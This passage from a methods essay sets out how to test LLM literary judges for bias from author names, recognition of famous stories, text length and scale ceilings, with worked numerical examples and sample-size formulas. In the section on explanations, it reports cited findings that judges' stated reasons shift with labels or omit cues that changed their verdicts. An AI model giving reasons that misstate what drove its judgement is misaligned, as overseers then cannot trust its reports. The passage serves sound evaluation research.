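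Suppose a judge adds 0.1 points for every 1,000 words. Between stories of 2,000 and 8,000 words, the limits Wang and Zhou set, the difference would be 0.6 points, more than three times the gap between canonical and pulp fiction. Yet this bias would lower a correlation of 0.60 between the text-only and title-only scores only to about 0.55, assuming that lengths are evenly spread and unrelated to quality, and that the text-only scores would have a standard deviation of 0.4 without the bias. The bias might not show in the average scores either, if another effect cancelled it.

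One can look for a length bias by subtracting each story's title-only score from its text-only score and checking whether the difference grows with length. If it does, that would suggest a length bias but not prove it, because longer stories may have merits that their reputations don't reflect, and a longer text gives the judge more chances to recognise the author.

Restricting the range of lengths helps, but with a range of 2,000 to 8,000 words, one story can still be four times as long as another. Padding answers to only 2.8 times their original length swayed three of Soumik's five judges. The range of 2,000 to 3,000 words in *Spoiler Alert* is much safer, though it excludes more stories.

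Length can't directly explain why the machine-written stories in SAGE got low title-only scores, because the judge saw no text when it gave them. The title-only scores were almost as low as the text-only scores, so if being short lowered the text-only scores, something else must have lowered the title-only ones by nearly the same amount.

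## How to design a test that separates these influences

SAGE varied whether the judge saw the text, and the label swaps varied the label shown with it. To separate the effects of the writing, the name and the judge's memory, a researcher has to make both changes in one experiment and have an independent measure of each story's quality.

The name is the easiest of the three influences to isolate, because the judge can rate the same text under different names. This test needs a set of manuscripts but no human readers. Recognition is harder to isolate, because nobody can make a famous story unfamiliar without changing it.

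### Eight conditions and one question

The design uses each of the four kinds of label both with and without the text. Statisticians call this a full factorial design because it includes every combination.

| Label | With the text | Without the text |
|---|---|---|
| None | Text-only score | Default score, from the rubric alone |
| Neutral ("Manuscript 47") | Shows whether any label at all changes the score | Should be close to the default |
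| Invented title, unknown author | Baseline for the name effect | Shows what an unfamiliar name suggests |
| Famous author | Shows what a reputation adds | Title-only score |

Every story should get every label. Kafka's name then appears on both his own story and an unpublished one by another writer, so the design includes both true and swapped labels. If the labels went on different stories, differences between the stories could look like effects of the labels. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) reports a similar problem in an audit of language models' decisions on hiring, lending and triage. The effect of an applicant's race seemed to depend on the wording of the instructions, but this came from differences in the mix of applications. The dependence vanished (−0.01 and −0.02 rating points) on applications that the different wordings had in common.

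A judge would recognize "The Metamorphosis" even under an unknown writer's name. The simplest solution is to give each story one plausible invented title and change only the author's name. The real title and author can be an extra condition for the published stories, and they belong in the title-only condition too. It also makes sense to use at least ten famous and ten unknown names, matched for sex, nationality and period, because a result from one name of each kind might apply only to those two names.

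The question must be the same in all eight conditions, which it was not in SAGE. A prompt could read:

> Rate the literary quality of this story from 1 to 5, using one decimal place. Some information may be missing. Give your best estimate in every case and return only the number.
>
> Title: [title, or "not supplied"]
>
> Author: [author, or "not supplied"]
>
> Text: [story, or "not supplied"]

The judge may refuse to rate a story it can't see. Refusals are worth counting, since a judge that refuses for unknown authors but not for Kafka is using the author to decide whether to give a rating.

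Each rating needs a new conversation, with the conditions in random order. The wording of the question should also vary. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that repeating one prompt measures only the randomness in the model's output, whereas anyone who uses a judge picks one wording and gets ratings affected by it. It adds that even three wordings give an imprecise estimate of how much the wording matters. One could write ten wordings and assign them to stories at random, using the same wording for all versions of a story.

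The results also go out of date. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, had models from five providers screen start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. One model, tested again a year later under the same identifier, had a significantly different pattern of bias. A researcher should therefore run all the conditions over the same few days, record the model's version and repeat the test when the provider changes the model.

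### Choosing and matching the stories

The experiment needs three groups of stories: famous ones, published but obscure ones, and unpublished ones by little-known writers. The obscure stories are needed because famous stories differ from unpublished ones in more than fame, since an editor accepted them and probably improved them. If the judge favours famous stories over obscure ones of the same period and quality, publication can't be the reason.

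To match the famous and obscure stories for quality, the researcher has readers rate each one without its title and author, using the same question and scale as the judge. The researcher discards ratings from readers who recognise the story. The texts should also be similar in length and identical in format. After all the ratings are collected, the researcher asks the judge in a separate conversation who wrote each story, since some famous stories may be unfamiliar to it and some obscure ones familiar.

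Matching famous and unpublished stories by their reader ratings can make an unbiased judge look biased. Suppose that if thousands of people rated each story, famous stories would average 4.2 and unpublished ones 3.2, with a standard deviation of 0.4 in each group. Only ten people rate each story, and their ratings of the same story have a standard deviation of 1. If a famous story and an unpublished one both average 3.8, their readers probably underrated the famous story and overrated the unpublished one. The best estimates of the averages from thousands of readers are 3.95 and 3.57. A judge that scored both stories perfectly would therefore favour the famous one by nearly 0.4 points, which would look like an effect of recognition.

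Using more readers shrinks the false gap, to about 0.14 with 40 readers per story. It is better to have new readers rate the stories after the matching and to analyze only the new ratings.

### A model of the score

For the conditions with a text, one can write each score as a sum:

score = overall average + story + label + story-by-label + noise

The story term is how far a story stands above or below the average under all labels. The label and story-by-label terms correspond to Popov's persistent and document-specific parts, and noise is the variation between repeated calls with an identical prompt. Four quantities matter most:

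- **Average label effect.** For each story, subtract the score under an unknown name from the score under a famous name, then average over all the stories.
- **Spread of the label effect.** This is the standard deviation of those differences across stories, after removing the part due to noise.
- **Recognition gap.** Take the text-only score minus the blind readers' score, average it over the stories the judge recognises, and subtract the same average for the stories it doesn't.
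- **Sensitivity to damage.** This is the number of points a story loses when someone deliberately makes the prose worse.

Noise between repeated calls makes it easy to overestimate how much the label's effect varies across stories. If repeated calls have a standard deviation of 0.3 and each story gets two calls per label, noise alone gives the differences between labels a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.3² / 2) = 0.30. An observed spread of 0.30 would then be no evidence that the label affects stories differently. With 12 calls per label, noise alone produces a standard deviation of only 0.12, so an observed spread of 0.30 would imply a true spread of about 0.27.

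A true standard deviation of 0.3 in the effect across stories is large. If the average effect is 0.1 and the effects are roughly normal, a famous name lowers the scores of about 37 percent of stories.

Having the judge rate deliberately damaged copies of the stories shows whether its scores respond to the quality of the text. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) made a similar check with factual questions before relying on its judges. They gave correct answers an average of 3.91 out of 5 and wrong answers 2.32, and when they could see the right answer, those averages changed to 4.90 and 1.60. Fiction has no answer key, so a damaged copy has to serve as the known bad example. The changes to voice and sentence structure in *What is Good?* would be a good starting point. Human readers should rate the damaged copies too, because the same edit may hurt one story more than another.

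### Two stories that readers rate equally

Suppose blind readers give a famous story and an unpublished one 3.8 each, and the judge's average scores are as follows.

| Story | Blind readers | Text only | Unknown name | Famous name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 3.8 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Unpublished | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 4.1 |

The text is the same across each row, so the difference between the scores in a row is the effect of the name. The famous name adds 4.5 − 4.3 = 0.2 points to the famous story and 4.1 − 3.8 = 0.3 to the unpublished one, an average of 0.25. If enough calls have averaged out the noise, the name alone caused these gains.

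In the text-only column, the judge scores the famous story 0.6 points higher than the readers do and gives the unpublished story the same score as they do. The judge saw no name, so a name can't explain the gap. The judge may remember the famous story, but it could also favor some feature of that story that readers don't value, or the two stories could be poorly matched. If 10 people read each story and their ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the difference between the two stories' average reader ratings has a standard error of 0.45, so a gap of 0.6 in one pair is weak evidence. An average gap of 0.6 over a hundred pairs would be much stronger evidence.

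If each story carried its usual kind of name, the famous one would score 4.5 and the other 3.8. One can split that 0.7 difference into 0.2 for the name and 0.5 for the famous story's lead when both have an unknown name, or into 0.3 for the name and 0.4 for its lead when both have a famous name. The splits differ because the name doesn't add the same amount to both stories. Averaging them gives 0.25 for the name and 0.45 for everything else about the famous story.

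Putting the unknown name on the famous story lowers its score by only 0.1 from the text-only score. Recognition may affect the score by more than that, because a judge that recognizes the story can detect that the name is false.

The judge's 3.8 for the unpublished story matches the readers' score, but if the rubric alone also produces 3.8, the judge may simply be giving its default. Damaging the prose can show whether the judge is responding to the text. Suppose flattening the prose lowers the judge's score by 1.2 points for the unpublished story and 0.8 for the famous one, while blind readers take 1.2 off both. The judge is then clearly responding to the unpublished text, and something seems to be keeping the famous story's score from falling as far. These drops also give a scale for the name effect of 0.25, which is a quarter of the judge's average drop of 1 point.

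### How many stories

For two separate groups of ratings, the usual formula is

*n* = 2*σ*²(1.96 + 1.28)² / *Δ*²

where *n* is the number of independent ratings per condition, *σ* is their standard deviation and *Δ* is the smallest difference worth detecting. The 1.96 sets the usual 5 percent threshold, and the 1.28 gives a 90 percent chance of detecting a difference of that size. With *σ* = 0.5 and *Δ* = 0.1, the result is 2 × 0.25 × 10.5 / 0.01, or about 525.

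"Independent" here means 525 different stories under each label. Rating 21 stories 25 times each also produces 525 ratings, but if the name happens to raise the scores of those 21 stories more than most, all the repeated ratings share that bias. Popov used a version of this formula in *Same Text, Different Filename* and arrived at about 600 ratings per label, but he divided them among only four documents.

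Rating the same stories under both labels is much more efficient, because differences in quality cancel out. If *τ* is the true spread of the label effect across stories, *σ* is now only the noise between calls, and each story gets *m* calls per label, then

number of stories = (*τ*² + 2*σ*²/*m*) × 10.5 / *Δ*²

More calls shrink the second term but do not change *τ*. With *τ* and *σ* both 0.3 and *Δ* still 0.1, the formula gives these numbers.

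| Calls per story and label | Stories needed | Total calls for two labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 284 | 568 |
| 2 | 190 | 760 |
| 5 | 133 | 1,330 |
| 10 | 114 | 2,280 |
| Unlimited | 95 | – |

Fewer than 95 stories is too few, however many calls are made. One call per label is the cheapest option, but it can't separate the spread from the noise, so about 133 stories with five calls each seems a sensible compromise. Calls are cheap; Popov paid about $36 for nearly 11,000, though his documents were shorter than most stories.

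Measuring the recognition gap takes far more data. If the judge and the average reader typically differ by 0.6 points on a story for reasons unrelated to fame, and using only ten readers per story adds sampling error, then detecting a recognition gap of 0.3 points takes about 108 matched pairs, and detecting one of 0.1 takes nearly 970. Few researchers could pay for that much reading, so small effects of recognition will probably go undetected.

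An experiment meant to show that a name makes no difference needs an equivalence test with a margin fixed in advance. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* declared margins of 0.090 rating points and 0.067 rank positions before its analysis, and reported the smallest effect each comparison could have detected. Researchers should also write down the main comparison, the rules for excluding stories and the number of calls before the first rating. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a preregistered audit of essay scoring, released the raw output of all 110,571 calls, so others can check such choices.

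### How the end of a scale can fake a bias

A scale from 1 to 5 can make a famous name appear to help weaker stories more, even when the name raises the judge's underlying score by the same amount for every story. Suppose it adds 0.4 points. A story at 3.8 rises to 4.2. A story at 4.8 would rise to 5.2, but the judge can't report a score above 5, so the story gains only 0.2, half as much as the weaker one.

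Famous stories tend to score near the top, so this error is easy to mistake for a finding about fame. In the worked example, the famous name added 0.2 to the famous story's score and 0.3 to the unpublished story's. A judge that had already recognised the famous story would produce the same pattern, because the name would give it no new information.

The upper limit of the scale can make a label appear to change the average score even when the underlying score stays the same. Suppose a story has an underlying score of 4.8 that varies between calls with a standard deviation of 0.2. Recording every score above 5 as 5 lowers the average slightly, to 4.78. If an odd label makes the judge less consistent, raising the standard deviation to 0.6 without changing the underlying score, the limit affects more of the scores and the average falls to 4.65. The label then appears to lower the story's score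 by 0.14 points. For a story with an underlying score of 3.8, the same label would produce a reduction of less than 0.01.

Whole-number scales cause a similar problem in the middle of the range. If a name adds 0.2, a story at 3.4 goes from a 3 to a 4, while a story at 3.0 stays a 3. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) ran its test for interactions on simulated answers in which the underlying effects simply added up. After the answers were rounded to the scale, the test gave false positives significantly more often than the intended 5 percent of the time in 19 of 20 settings. The paper counts these as real interactions on the answer scale, which is fair, because an editor with a cut-off at 4 would accept the first story because of the name but not the second. But the result doesn't show that the name affects the judge's underlying assessment more for some stories than for others.

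Allowing decimals only partly helps, because judges reuse a few values. Three values (3.5, 4.5 and 5.8) made up 76 percent of Claude Sonnet 5.5's ratings in Popov's first experiment. An average effect of 0.1 may therefore mean that one rating in ten rose from 3.5 to 4.5 while the rest did not change.

The best protection against ceiling effects is to choose stories that score in the middle of the scale, as Popov did with his documents. This is difficult with famous stories, so the researcher should at least report how many scores are at the top of the scale under each label, and repeat the analysis without stories that score near the top. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), which studies how earlier scores in the prompt affect a judge, made this kind of check. The drop in ratings looked larger near the top of the scale, but the average change away from the top was still −0.227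 points (interval −0.343 to −0.098), so closeness to the top couldn't explain the whole effect.

Statistical models can also allow for the limits. *Difference-in-Differences for Ordinal Outcomes* (Yamauchi, 2019) argues that subtracting one group's change from another's is inappropriate for such ratings because it assumes a linear outcome. An ordered model instead assumes a continuous underlying score, which the label shifts, and a set of thresholds. The judge reports a 4 when the underlying score lies between two of these thresholds. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) fits such a model to judges' scores, with an interaction term like the story-by-label term here.

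A Tobit model is a simpler alternative that treats every 5 as "5 or more". In *The As-If Machine* (2026), which surveyed people about policy, fewer than 1 percent of answers to one question were at the top of the scale, and the Tobit model hardly changed the estimated effect (0.13 instead of 0.12). In a second study, the treatment moved another 7 to 11 percent of people to the top, and the Tobit estimates were larger than the ordinary ones. Neither model helps much when a judge gives almost every story a 5, because the scores don't show how far above the limit the stories would have gone.

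### Testing the judge's explanations

*Faithful or Fabricated?* swaps labels to test whether the reasons a judge gives are its real ones. Reasons that come from the texts should stay much the same after the swap.

Five small open models compared pairs of summaries under five conditions. In the first four, the models saw no labels, true labels naming each summary's source (a language model or an older program), reversed labels, or a "placebo" badge that sounds credible but carries no information. In the fifth, they judged with reversed labels and were then shown the true ones. In most of the experiments, the same language model had paraphrased both summaries, so there was no reason to prefer either.

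Judges that gave a direct verdict changed it 76 to 85 percent of the time after learning the true labels. In the paper's remedy, the judge first writes notes with quotations, then scores from the notes alone and may not alter them. With this procedure, only 5 to 22 percent of verdicts changed. Explanations also changed with the label when the verdict stayed the same. About 43 percent of explanations from Mistral 7B leaned towards the label, compared with 25 to 35 percent from Llama 3.1 8B and at most 10 percent from each of the other three models.

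Some of these results are hard to interpret. The paper's main measure compares verdicts with and without labels, and gives the share of all movement that goes towards the text the label favours. For direct verdicts, this share was 1.00 with true labels and about 0 with reversed ones. The paper takes the 0 to mean that the judges resisted misleading labels, but a judge cannot tell which labels are misleading when both texts are paraphrases by the same model. A judge that moved towards the same text whether the labels were true or reversed would also produce these numbers.

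The measure is also a ratio, so it can be high even when few verdicts shift, which makes the size of the shift more useful. In a test with padded summaries, judges that reasoned through set criteria scored 0.90 to 0.97 on the measure, although only 9 to 14 percent of verdicts shifted towards the padding.

The high rate of changed verdicts needs a control too, because a judge may take any correction as a hint that its first answer was wrong. Repeating the same labels in the second message would show how many verdicts change anyway. The remedy allowed many more ties, which were the right answer for these pairs, but we don't know whether it would help a judge choose between a good story and a slightly better one. The paper gives no confidence intervals, and it didn't test fiction or large models.

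The idea still transfers well to stories. One would collect explanations in separate calls, since asking for reasons can change the score, and compare those written under a famous name with those written under an unknown one. The neutral label is the baseline, because even a trivial prompt change may alter an answer's wording. People who don't know which label the judge was given could mark whether each explanation praises or faults a given feature, such as the dialogue.

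Another approach is to change the feature that the judge praises. In *What is Good?*, DeepSeek R1 praised the vocabulary of famous passages but lowered its scores very little when Moëll simplified that vocabulary. He suggests that the model's stated reasons may differ from its actual ones here. If a judge attributes a story's score of 4.5 to its dialogue, making the dialogue blander should lower the score more than an equally large change to something the judge didn't mention.

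Searching the explanations for the author's name is not enough to detect its influence, as the label swaps showed. Other cues can also affect a verdict without appearing in the explanation. *Context Over Content* (2026) told judges about the stakes of their verdicts, which made them more lenient by 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points on average. The reasoning model among them never acknowledged this information in 4,560 judgements.

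### What different results would support

| Result | What it supports | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A famous name raises the score of the same texts | The judge uses the name | Scores near 5 may hide part of the effect |
| The average label effect is near zero but its spread is large | The name helps some stories and hurts others | Too few calls per story can make noise look like spread |
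| Every label raises scores equally, even "Manuscript 47" | The judge reacts to having a label, not to reputation | The neutral label may suggest something, such as a submission to a magazine |
| Text-only scores exceed readers' ratings only for stories the judge can name | Recognition raises the score | The readers' ratings may be poorly matched, or the judge may like the style of famous authors |
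| Text-only scores exceed readers' ratings equally for stories it can and can't name | The judge is generous in general | It may recognise stories without being able to name them |
| Unpublished stories score close to the default, and damage hardly matters | The judge barely assesses the text | The damage may have been too slight, which readers' ratings would show |
| Damage costs famous stories less than unpublished ones, though readers mark both down equally | Memory of the original props up the score | The scale may have compressed one group's losses |
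| Title-only and text-only scores match story by story, but swapping names changes nothing | The judge doesn't use the name when it has the text | It may recognise the stories and ignore the false names |
| The name effect differs between groups, but not in an ordered model | The end of the scale created the difference | The model's assumptions may be wrong |
| Explanations follow the label while scores stay the same | The stated reasons are unreliable | The scores may still be sound |
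| Names and recognition make no difference within a narrow margin, and damage lowers scores as much as readers say it should | The judge rates the text | The result holds for this model version and for stories like these |
| Nothing is significant and the intervals are wide | Nothing yet | The experiment needs more stories |
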